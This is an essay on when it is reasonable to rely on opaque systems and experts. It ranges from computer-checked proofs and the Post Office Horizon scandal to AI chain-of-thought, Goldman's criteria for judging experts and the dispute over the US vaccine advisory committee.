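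Julian Newman thinks opacity is a symptom of bad engineering. Well-built software is modular, so people can find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity on purpose, because programmers hide the details of one part so that colleagues working on another needn't think about them. Both claims seem right. Modular design lets someone check each part, but it doesn't let anyone check the whole. The 99 physicists who wrote the paper on charmed particles were in the same situation.

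Other critics object to ignoring a system's internal features. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) argues that these features are indispensable to the system's reliability. Durán has moved in the opposite direction. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and that the evidence for reliability lies outside the algorithm. Its example is an unreliable algorithm that sorts suspects into criminals and non-criminals. If access to the inner workings were enough for justification, anyone who could inspect them would be justified in believing the algorithm when it classified a suspect as a criminal.

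That is a good argument against being satisfied with transparency, but a weaker one against relying on understanding. A person who could predict when the sorting algorithm would fail would know when not to believe it, perhaps even before anyone had compiled a record of its mistakes.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) give a different reason why the user's understanding matters. People form beliefs by interpreting a system's output, so the process that has to be reliable includes the user. They imagine a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude beyond reasonable doubt that it is a door, while someone who knows the limits of such labels will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for the informed user but an unreliable one for the novice.

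Their main case is KIARA, a real project to develop a robot that explores places with a possible radiation hazard. Suppose a police officer uses it to search a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot maps the radiation, but its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, and a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta radiation, which the map then doesn't show. An officer who knows this can use the map safely, but one who doesn't may walk into a dangerous room because the map looks clear.

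Schmidt and Blatt add that a system needs to be right more often when mistakes are more harmful, as the cost-of-checking rule also implies. They doubt that most users could judge whether it is right often enough, so they want independent certifiers to do so, using a document in which the developers list the system's main parts, the design choices, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. The officer could then rely on people who understand the robot, even if she doesn't fully understand it herself. But she wouldn't know from a certificate alone which parts of the map to doubt, so Schmidt and Blatt also want certified training in the map's limits.

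### Knowing which outputs to check

We can calculate how much such training helps. Suppose the engineer's program gives the right size for 98% of beams, so 200 of every 10,000 are wrong. Nine tenths of the beams are routine, and the program sizes 99.8% of those correctly. In the other tenth, the builders will cut large holes for pipes and ducts. The program treats every beam as solid, so it sizes only about 82% of these correctly. Of the 200 errors, 18 are among the 9,000 routine beams and 182 are among the 1,000 with holes.

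If the engineer has time to check 1,000 beams and picks them at random, he will reach about 20 of the errors. If he knows that the program ignores holes, he can instead check the 1,000 beams that will have holes and reach 182 of the errors, or 91%. The beams he leaves unchecked are also safer to accept, because 99.8% of them are right instead of 98%.

This assumes that he recognises every unusual beam. The table shows what happens if he doesn't.

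| Which 1,000 beams he checks | Errors reached | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 20 | 10% |
| All the unusual beams | 182 | 91% |
| 600 unusual beams and 400 routine ones | 110 | 55% |
| Only routine beams, which he thinks are the risky ones | 2 | 1% |

Even a partial understanding of the program's weaknesses is much better than none, but a mistaken understanding is worse than none because it leads him to check the wrong beams. If he wrongly believed that the program was most likely to fail on long solid beams, for example, he would do better to choose at random which beams to check.

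In the earlier example, a check cost £20 and caught 80% of errors, each of which cost £1,000. Checking an average beam would save £16 on average, which is less than the check costs, so someone who knew only the overall success rate should check nothing. But someone who could identify the unusual beams should check all of those, because each check would save about £146 on average.

An engineer who knows that the program treats beams as solid can predict that it will make mistakes on beams with holes before it makes any. The firm could also decide what to check without knowing why the mistakes happen. It could keep separate records for beams with and without holes, notice that the program did much worse on one group, and tell its staff to check that group. Many organisations decide what to inspect this way. But the records would show the difference only after the program had made mistakes and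 people had found them. Beams also differ in so many ways that somebody would have to think of sorting them by holes rather than by length, storey or the day of the week.

He can also predict when the overall success rate will change. Suppose his firm has mostly designed warehouses and now wins a contract for a hospital, where half the beams need holes for pipes and ducts. The program hasn't changed, but it will now be right about 91% of the time instead of 98%. Someone who relied on the old figure would not expect the drop.

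### Proofs that no one has read

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step, finishing in 2014.

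A program of this kind is called a proof checker. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which every line must be an axiom or a definition or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A small part of the program, the kernel, tests each step and rejects any that the rules don't allow, so the proof can come from any source, including a careless student or an AI model.

Nobody can survey the whole formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, and Durán and Formanek would rightly call it opaque. But a specialist can survey the kernel of the program that checked it. In HOL Light, one of the checkers Hales's team used, the kernel is only a few hundred lines long. Anyone who is still worried can run the proof through a second checker written by other people. The reason for believing the proof can therefore be understood even though the whole proof can't be surveyed, and this is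 about the best position anyone can be in to accept something they haven't checked.

The kernel cannot test whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises it with a faulty definition of "prime" that includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The kernel will rightly accept it, but it isn't a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. A reader therefore has to check the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and make sure the author hasn't added the hard part as an extra axiom.

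That can take expertise, but it is far less work than reading the proof. It is also the most efficient form of selective checking, because a reader who understands the checker knows that almost all the remaining risk lies in a few pages. In most systems, the risk can't be confined to so small a part. A proof checker could establish that the engineer's program solves its equations correctly, but not that the architect's plans show the right loads or that the steel is as strong as the supplier promised.

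Someone can accept a theorem on these grounds without understanding it. For 2027, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to come with a video in which at least one author explains it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone would study it. Their authors probably couldn't explain the result well or suggest what to work on next.

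According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last about 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. The organisers got about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and thought they would probably get 1,200 to 1,600 this time. The public list has 1,665 papers, even though the new rules limit each author to five.

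STOC wants the conference to be a place where researchers learn from one another, and an author who can only report that a proof is correct has little to teach them. This is a reason to turn away even a correct theorem if its author can't explain it. The paper has to establish by itself that the theorem is true, and the video tests whether the author can explain it. The test is imperfect because people can rehearse half an hour of material that they would struggle to defend under questioning. The organisers describe all the new rules as experiments.

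### The Post Office and its accounts

Britain's Post Office also accepted a computer's outputs without understanding how it could fail. From 1999 it installed an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of these branches and had to cover any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed that a branch held less money than it should, the Post Office generally assumed that the money was missing and that the sub-postmaster had lost or stolen it. It demanded repayment from many sub-postmasters and prosecuted others, and the courts wrongly convicted hundreds.

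There were plenty of warnings. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. In 2007 a High Court judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and ordered him to pay about £26,000, and the legal costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In 2010, shortly before the trial of another sub-postmaster, Seema Misra, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. Nobody told her lawyers, and Misra went to prison while pregnant. The High Court found only in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so.

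The Post Office needed to know how often Horizon was right when it showed a shortfall before deciding whether to believe that a sub-postmaster had lost money. It couldn't work this out from the enormous number of transactions Horizon processed correctly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that in a given month 10 branches out of 10,000 have really lost money and the software creates a false shortfall in 10 others. The accounts are right for 99.9% of branches, yet half the shortfalls are false. The Post Office could have learned how often shortfalls were real only by investigating them with an open mind.

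English law made the error harder to correct. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

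Like the non-reductionist's rule about testimony, this rule allows people to accept an output until they meet a defeater. It spares lawyers from having to prove in every trial that the clock on a cash machine was right, but it works only if the people who have the defeaters bring them forward. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence of Horizon's faults, which the defendants needed. A sub-postmaster could say that she hadn't taken the money and that the figures made no sense, but she couldn't inspect the software to find out why. The prosecution could then treat her failure to find a fault as though it were evidence that there was none.

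The older rule might not have saved her. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working properly, though this showed little more than that nobody had noticed a problem. Horizon's most damaging faults were also hard to notice, because the figures they produced looked like ordinary losses. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, calls both the old rule and the presumption outdated. It points out in its submission that software now helps to identify suspects and write witness statements and crime reports, and that many of these outputs are probabilistic. Knowing that such a system was "operating correctly" is little help in deciding whether to accept its output, because it can do exactly what its designers intended and still be wrong about a particular suspect.

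The submission was a response to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the rule in England and Wales. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, criticised the "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence, as National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports. The government suggested that the law might need to treat software-generated evidence differently from text messages and social media posts. It also conceded that removing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court about its computer's accuracy, although defendants might be better able to question the evidence. The call for evidence had closed by 2026, but it did not itself change the law. That would take an Act of Parliament or a new ruling from the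 higher courts.

Abolishing the presumption outright would help a defendant like Misra only if the prosecution then had to hand over the error logs. Requiring that disclosure seems the more important reform. A court that saw a list of known bugs could decide whether they might explain a shortfall, whichever side had the burden of proof.

### Thinking that one understands

The engineer who checked only long solid beams would have reached 1% of the errors and felt as confident as the one who reached 91%. So it matters whether people can tell when they understand a system.

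In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments suggesting that people often overestimate how well they understand how things work. The researchers asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood things such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. The students then wrote the most detailed step-by-step explanation they could of how some of these things work, and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, as many students had discovered while writing that they knew less than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

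General overconfidence doesn't explain this, because testing people on other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, the plots of films or how to bake biscuits, lowered their ratings of what they knew much less or not at all. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that devices are especially misleading because people can work out a good deal while looking at the parts, and then mistake this for an explanation they could give from memory. People also seldom have to explain how a lock works, but they often retell the plot of a film.

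The experiments measured how well people could explain a device, but someone who explains a lock poorly may still know that it jams in cold weather. That knowledge is more useful for deciding what to check than being able to draw the pins. The experiments therefore don't rule out relying on one's understanding of a complicated system, but they do show that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence of actual understanding. People deciding whether to trust their understanding of a system need to test that understanding.

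The engineer could do this by marking the beams he expects the program to get wrong, then checking 100 of those and 100 of the others. If he understands the program as well as he thinks, he should find about 18 errors in the first batch and probably none in the second. If he finds two in each, he should go back to checking at random. Writing out an explanation takes less work and will expose some gaps in his understanding, which is one reason STOC's videos may help authors as well as reviewers.

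### Aids that are usually right

Even people who understand a system's weaknesses can stop looking for them. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do two manual tasks in a simple flight simulation while also monitoring an automated aid that detected and fixed engine faults. The volunteers had to step in when the aid missed a fault. They caught only about a third of the faults the aid missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the engine caught nearly all of them.

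The last result suggests that the problem, which psychologists call complacency, involved more than too much belief in the machine. People had other work to do, so they took their attention away from the part that seemed to be working without their help. Nguyen's account of trust as a way of saving attention predicts this.

Selective checking may help here too. An engineer who checks beams at random finds an error in one of every 50 checks and could easily become bored. If he checks only the beams with holes, he finds an error in nearly one of every five. It should be easier to stay alert for mistakes that turn up several times a day.

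Many AI models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users can often see these steps or a summary of them, which gives them a new reason to think they understand the system. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that seeing the steps can encourage people to defer to a model for bad reasons. The steps look like a person thinking a problem through, so users come to regard the model as the kind of thing that could make a judgement for them. That alone doesn't make them defer, since, as Lack and colleagues point out, most people can think and we still wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a dose of medicine. People defer when they also believe the model is more capable than they are.

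Lack and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Most of the evidence they cite concerns explanations that accompany an AI's advice, which are similar to displayed reasoning but not the same. In one study of medical decisions, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and remarked that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more inclined to follow the AI when it was wrong, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its bad advice. Other work found that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random.

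They also note that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most searches are about things that hardly matter. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg doesn't need to verify the answer. A better reason for concern is that chatbot users often never find out whether the answer was right. Lack and colleagues contrast chatbots with a washing machine that underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to ignore the estimate because she is there when the cycle ends.

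They therefore want hospitals to judge an AI tool as doctors judge a drug, by whether good trials show that patients do better with it. They cite Alex John London, who argues that such evidence matters more in medicine than knowing the mechanism. But trials cover particular uses, and a model that is good at detecting pneumonia on chest scans may be much worse at recognising rare diseases. People who think of the model as a skilled doctor are likely to assume otherwise, because a human radiologist who can do one can usually do the other. Lack and colleagues accept that someone can reasonably rely on an AI summary of articles she has chosen if she checks it against the originals and knows that the tool won't verify the articles or notice what is missing from them.

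Their main objection to displayed reasoning is that it may not describe how the model reached its answer, and several studies have found that it sometimes doesn't. They conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. That goes too far, because a chain of reasoning can be a useful argument even if it doesn't describe what went on inside the model. Nobody needs to know how a mathematician came up with a proof to check it. If a model lists the loads it added up to size a beam, an engineer can see that it left out the roof load, whether or not the list reflects what the model did.

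The engineer can do this because he knows what a complete list would contain. A layperson who reads that a mole is probably harmless because its border is regular can't tell whether the border is regular enough, or whether regularity matters. She should trust the verdict only as much as the model's record on moles warrants, even though it came with reasons. Whether the verdict should replace a doctor's judgement is a separate question.

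## How can a non-expert tell which experts to trust?

Suppose two dermatologists examine the same mole, and one wants to remove it while the other thinks it is harmless. Their patient can't tell who is right by looking at the mole. Judging the dermatologists seems no easier, because she would have to read moles well herself to find out which of them reads moles better. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

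Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other and she has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use. A general rule that it's reasonable to believe what people say doesn't help, since she can't believe both. A juror has a similar problem when two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime, but she can check whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman suggests five equivalent things to check about experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

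### What an outsider can observe

The patient can ask the dermatologists to debate the question in front of her. Much of what they say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone in the field could check it. She also can't judge how strongly their evidence supports their conclusions. But she can notice that one of them answers every objection while the other never does, which is some reason to think that the first knows more, even if she can't assess the answers themselves.

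Speed and polish are also signs of mastery, but unreliable ones, because witnesses can be coached in both. The legal scholar Scott Brewer points out that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people pay for it, as they did in the time of the sophists and still do in court. The pattern of objection and reply is also easy to fake in a live debate, because someone who makes twenty bad points in the time it takes to answer two will leave eighteen unanswered. Written exchanges are harder to rig this way because the other side has time to respond.

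She could also count how many other dermatologists agree with each of them. Goldman warns that a guru's opinion doesn't become more credible because a thousand followers share it, nor a rumour because people repeat it. Another expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first one been wrong. So Goldman doesn't think creationists would deserve more belief than evolutionary biologists just because they outnumbered them.

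Campaigners can create a false impression of agreement by collecting signatures. The Global Warming Petition Project lists more than 31,000 Americans with science degrees who deny that there is convincing evidence of a coming climate catastrophe. By the project's own count, 39 of them trained in climatology. Millions of Americans have science degrees, so the list could be this long even if almost all of them disagreed with the petition.

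Degrees, licences and professional ratings record what other experts thought of someone. Goldman treats them as a further kind of agreement, because examiners pass people who have mastered the methods they favour and who accept what they regard as the basic facts. A patient who checks the medical register can usually catch a doctor who bought a diploma from a fake university, but she is much less likely to notice when a whole profession certifies its members in something that doesn't work. Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, gives the example of experts licensed by Scientology.

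Information about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid mainly for analyses they expected to be favourable, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone distorted the results. Either way, a reader who knows only who paid should give less weight to a favourable company-sponsored analysis.

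A non-expert should trust an expert's advice less when the expert stands to gain from it, and more when it goes against his interest. In the earlier calculation, the surgeon's advice moved the probability that a patient needed the operation from 50% to 90% if he recommended it, or to 10% if he advised against it. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation might recommend it to 99% of the patients who need it and 50% of those who don't. His recommendation would raise the probability only to about 66%, but his advice against operating would lower it to about 2%.

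People can hide their interests, and their opponents can exaggerate or invent them. A bias that a whole field shares is worse, because the other experts and the examiners have it too. Goldman mentions research communities that overstate the strength of their findings to outsiders when competing for funding.

### Records that anyone can check

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, even though scoring an expert's past answers seems to require knowing the right ones. He points out that a statement only experts can judge at one time can be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, only astronomers could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether they were right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

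Success is also better evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is less likely. Landing a spacecraft on the moon, for example, is much stronger evidence than correctly predicting a coin flip. Once novices have identified a few experts by their results, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train and recommend. A patient may therefore have an indirect reason to trust a dermatologist whose results they have never seen.

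Track records can be faked in several ways. A tipster who knows nothing about shares can tell 512 people that a share will rise this week and another 512 that it will fall, then split those who got the correct tip in the same way each week. After ten weeks, one person will have received ten correct predictions in a row. Other records are honest but uninformative. A forecaster in a desert can be right 98% of the time by always predicting a dry day, and a surgeon who turns away the sickest patients can have better results than a more skilful colleague who accepts them.

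A patient's own recovery can mislead her in the same way, since most colds get better whatever the doctor prescribes. Bloodletting probably survived for centuries partly because many patients recovered. A track record is good evidence of expertise only if it includes failures as well as successes, and people without the expertise would have done worse.

Even very young children pay attention to past accuracy. In 2005, Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris published experiments with 119 preschoolers in all. The children watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The adults then gave conflicting names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate adult and accepted her name for the new object. Three-year-olds didn't show this preference, but they did prefer a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted that she didn't.

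In a 2007 study by Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues, children chose between two adults, one who was right 100% or 75% of the time and another who was right 25% of the time or never. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate adult in every combination, but three-year-olds did so only when that adult had made no mistakes. In an experiment by Vikram Jaswal and Leslie Neely, past accuracy counted for more than status. Three- and four-year-olds preferred to learn a word from an adult rather than another child, unless the adult had been unreliable and the child reliable.

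Trust based on familiarity is harder to override. Kathleen Corriveau and Harris had 61 children aged three to five choose whether to trust their own teacher or a stranger. After hearing their teacher misname familiar objects, the three-year-olds trusted her about as much as before. The four-year-olds trusted her somewhat less, and the five-year-olds less still.

Unlike the patient with the mole, these children could check the answers themselves, because they already knew what a ball and a cup were called, and the adults' mistakes were obvious. Adult non-experts can do something similar whenever an expert talks about something they already know. If a dermatologist gets a patient's age wrong and confuses her left arm with her right, she learns something about how careful he is with facts, though not much about how well he can assess moles.

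### Fields with no test for outsiders

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In a 2011 article, she argues that someone with an ordinary secondary education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. Laypeople can rank sources by how close their training is to the question, from people with no science degree to leading researchers in the field. They can look for signs of dishonesty, such as past fraud or misrepresenting opponents, and of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or repeating a claim without answering its critics. Then they can find out what the most qualified and trustworthy sources agree on.

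Her main example is climate change, where these judgments are fairly easy. Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of scientific papers on the subject published between 1993 and 2003. Three quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that human activity was warming the climate, a quarter took no position, and none rejected it.

Anderson's criteria help a person find the leading researchers in a field, but they don't show whether the field itself is sound. A similar search could identify the world's leading astrologers, who have trained for years, read one another's work and agree that the planets influence people's lives. Nguyen addresses this by asking whether a field has a litmus test, meaning a kind of success that outsiders can recognise. Anyone can test an axe-thrower's skill by watching whether the axe hits the target. People without training can't judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations,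 but they can see that planes rarely crash. That justifies some trust in the field, and so in the people it certifies.

Good work in particle physics or number theory looks like gibberish to most people, and it has no obvious practical results by which they could judge it. But fields use each other's results. Nguyen trusts nuclear engineers because their reactors work, and extends that trust to the physicists whose results the engineers use. Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. Distrust can spread in the same way. If every field that borrowed from an imaginary discipline called theoretical Jungian macroeconomics began to fail its own tests, an outsider could stop trusting the discipline without understanding it.

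Such links support only the parts of a field that the practical work depends on. Reactors are good evidence for nuclear physics but almost none for string theory. Outsiders can now test number theory another way, by seeing whether a proof checker accepts a proof. Some subjects offer neither kind of check, so outsiders can't tell which experts to trust. Sceptics about moral expertise often argue that ethics is one of these subjects, because bad moral advice doesn't lead to failures as obvious as a plane crash.

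Anderson is right about climate science, but partly because outsiders can check its predictions. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on temperature. Without results like these, an outsider applying her criteria would learn only that the people who call themselves climate scientists agree with one another. The criteria have the same limit in any field where outsiders can never check the experts' claims.

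### When experience makes people better

Doctors, investors and fire officers often judge by feel. Whether outsiders should trust these judgements depends largely on whether the experts could have learned from their work to judge well. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuitions of fire commanders, expected to disagree about this, but in a joint 2009 paper they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and people must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

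Outcomes can be uncertain even in a regular environment. Good poker players lose many hands, but the game has stable odds, so they can learn to play better. It is also possible to meet one of the conditions without meeting another.

| Judgement | Do the cues predict the outcome? | Does the person find out soon? |
|---|---|---|
| An anaesthetist adjusts a dose | Yes | Yes, usually within minutes |
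| A fire commander senses that a floor may collapse | Often | Yes |
| A radiologist decides that a scan is clear | Largely | Often late or never |
| A stock picker expects a share to beat the market | Barely | Yes |
| A pundit predicts a country's politics in twenty years | Barely | No |

A stock picker gets constant feedback, but most of it is noise, so he may learn superstitions from it. A radiologist works with real signs of disease but may never hear about the tumour she missed. One profession can include some tasks with useful feedback and others without it. A therapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but rarely learns how former patients are doing ten years later, so her sense of what to say next deserves more trust than her long-term predictions.

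Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. His record would have impressed any novice who checked it. He was presumably confident too, but Kahneman and Klein don't regard confidence as a reliable sign of accuracy.

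A patient can apply these conditions without knowing any medicine by asking her dermatologist how he finds out when he is wrong. A laboratory examines the moles he removes and reports back within days or weeks, but he may hear nothing about a mole he leaves alone unless it turns out to be cancer and the patient comes back to him. He therefore probably learns more from the moles he removes, unless his clinic follows up both kinds. The conditions matter less when an expert relies on trials or calculations. An epidemiologist doesn't need good intuition about vaccines if she has compared large groups of people who did and didn't get them.

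### Experts outside their subject

Someone can pass all these tests and still be a poor guide to a neighbouring subject. Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for people who are competent in one field but judge questions in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and then spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found that high doses did not help people with advanced cancer.

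Trespassers, who give opinions outside their own field, are easy to mistake for experts because they have real credentials and successes and are used to being right. A novice who sees only "Nobel laureate" or "professor" can't tell that the person is trespassing, so she needs to check which field the person is an expert in, as Anderson's ranking requires.

A rule against speaking outside one's field would be too strict, though. Many questions belong to several fields. Deciding how to close schools in an epidemic takes some knowledge of infection, education and economics, and no one is expert in all three. Skills also sometimes transfer between fields, so a statistician may find a mistake in a medical trial that the doctors missed. Ballantyne mainly advises trespassers to be less confident and to consult the people who work in the field. A non-expert can apply the same standard by checking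 whether the statistician raised the criticism with the doctors and how they responded.

Another kind of limit is that expertise in facts does not extend to values. No amount of surgical training would make the surgeon an expert on how much a violinist should mind numb fingers. When experts say people should do something, they are usually combining a factual claim with a view about which risks are worth taking, and a layperson can accept the factual claim but question the view about risk.

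### Competence and shared interests

In *Should one trust experts?*, Duijf (2021) combines competence and interests in one model. A layperson must choose between two options, one of which serves her interests better. Alone, she picks the better one with probability L, which is a little over one half. An expert answers the underlying factual question correctly with a higher probability, E. If his interests align with hers, he recommends the better option for her with probability E. If they conflict, a correct answer leads him to recommend the worse one, so his advice is right only with probability 1 − E.

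Interests can also align on some occasions and not on others. If a is the probability that they align, the chance that his advice is right for her is

q = aE + (1 − a)(1 − E),

and she should defer when q is greater than L. Suppose she would be right 55% of the time by herself. If the expert is right about the facts 90% of the time, she should defer as long as their interests align more than about 56% of the time. If he is right only 60% of the time, they need to align more than 75% of the time. Someone can therefore be rational to follow a very competent expert who only partly shares her interests. Duijf draws the hopeful conclusion that reducing distrust in science may only require people to believe that scientists share at least some of their interests.

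Experts in the model need not be selfish. In Duijf's example, a scientist tells a parent that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't cause autism. The scientist thinks mainly about public health and the parent about her own child, so they may want different amounts of evidence before acting on the claim.

Duijf argues that it can be impossible for a layperson to work out how competent an expert is and how far his interests align with hers. Under the formula, an expert who is right about the facts 70% of the time and always shares her interests gives her the right advice 70% of the time. So does one who is right about the facts 90% of the time and shares her interests 75% of the time. However long she watched them, she could not tell the two apart by how often their advice was right for her.

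The task is harder if she never learns which option was better, because then she can observe only how often she and the expert disagree. If she is right 55% of the time, she will disagree on 46% of questions with an expert who is right for her 90% of the time, and on 48% with one who is right 70% of the time. She would need roughly 5,000 questions to tell these rates apart reliably. If she is only guessing, she will disagree with every expert half the time, so she can't tell them apart this way.

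Duijf concludes that a layperson can sometimes rationally refuse to defer to someone she knows to be more competent, though he doesn't claim that she ought to distrust the expert. That seems right, but for many decisions she doesn't need to know whether an expert's mistakes come from ignorance or from divided loyalties. If the expert has been right 70% of the time and she has been right 55% of the time, she does better to rely on the expert either way. She needs to know the cause mainly when circumstances change. For example, if a surgeon starts to earn a fee for each operation, his old record becomes a worse guide to his next recommendation, however skilled he is.

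The model also makes conflicts of interest look more damaging than they usually are. An expert whose interests always opposed a layperson's would be very useful to her, since she could do the opposite of whatever he recommended. Real conflicts tend to bias advice in one direction on some questions and don't affect the rest, so a layperson who knows the direction can allow for it.

### Whose vaccine advice?

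American parents have recently had to choose between government experts and professional medical groups. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on who should get which vaccines. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, removed all 17 of the committee's members and appointed others. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

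*US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cuts on 16 March, set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of its members from serving. Those votes had weakened the advice on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. The administration has appealed only against the ban on members. At the hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy hadn't explained why the law allowed the ban.

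Raymond reported in October that the committee had not met since Murphy's ruling. Stobbe, in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, describes the effect on a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults and that the drug regulator had approved. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), a charter issued in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines, and the health department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December. CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations* reports that President Trump has also ordered the CDC to "realign" its childhood recommendations. Meanwhile, the academy publishes its own schedule, which AAP (2026) says is based on continuing review of the latest scientific data for each vaccine.

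Kennedy said in 2025 that the old committee had persistent conflicts of interest and approved almost any vaccine put before it, and that replacing everyone would restore public confidence. Federal officials defended the January cuts by pointing out that comparable countries recommend fewer vaccines. In court, the administration's lawyer argued that the ban stops Kennedy from rebuilding the committee, because a judge might block any new members too. The medical groups say Kennedy's appointees lack the necessary expertise and make recommendations that contradict the scientific evidence. Murphy agreed that they lack expertise, calling them "distinctly unqualified", and found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced committees.

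In the terms of Duijf's model, Kennedy's main complaint was about the old advisers' interests, while the medical groups object mostly to the new advisers' competence. Outsiders can check much of both. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in 2025 that the share of ACIP members reporting a financial conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, so Kennedy's charge would have been much stronger 25 years earlier. To judge competence, a parent can look up whether a committee member has researched vaccines or infectious disease, which takes minutes and no medical training.

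Both sides have interests. Vaccine manufacturers donate to the academy, as Kennedy has pointed out. Kennedy used to lead Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group. CIDRAP's *Kennedy questions vaccine safety at Children’s Health Defense event* reports that he told the group's conference that its supporters have a "strong and steadfast friend in the White House". The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter, is one of the groups that sued. A parent who dismissed everyone with an interest would have nobody left to ask, so she has to rely more on the other evidence.

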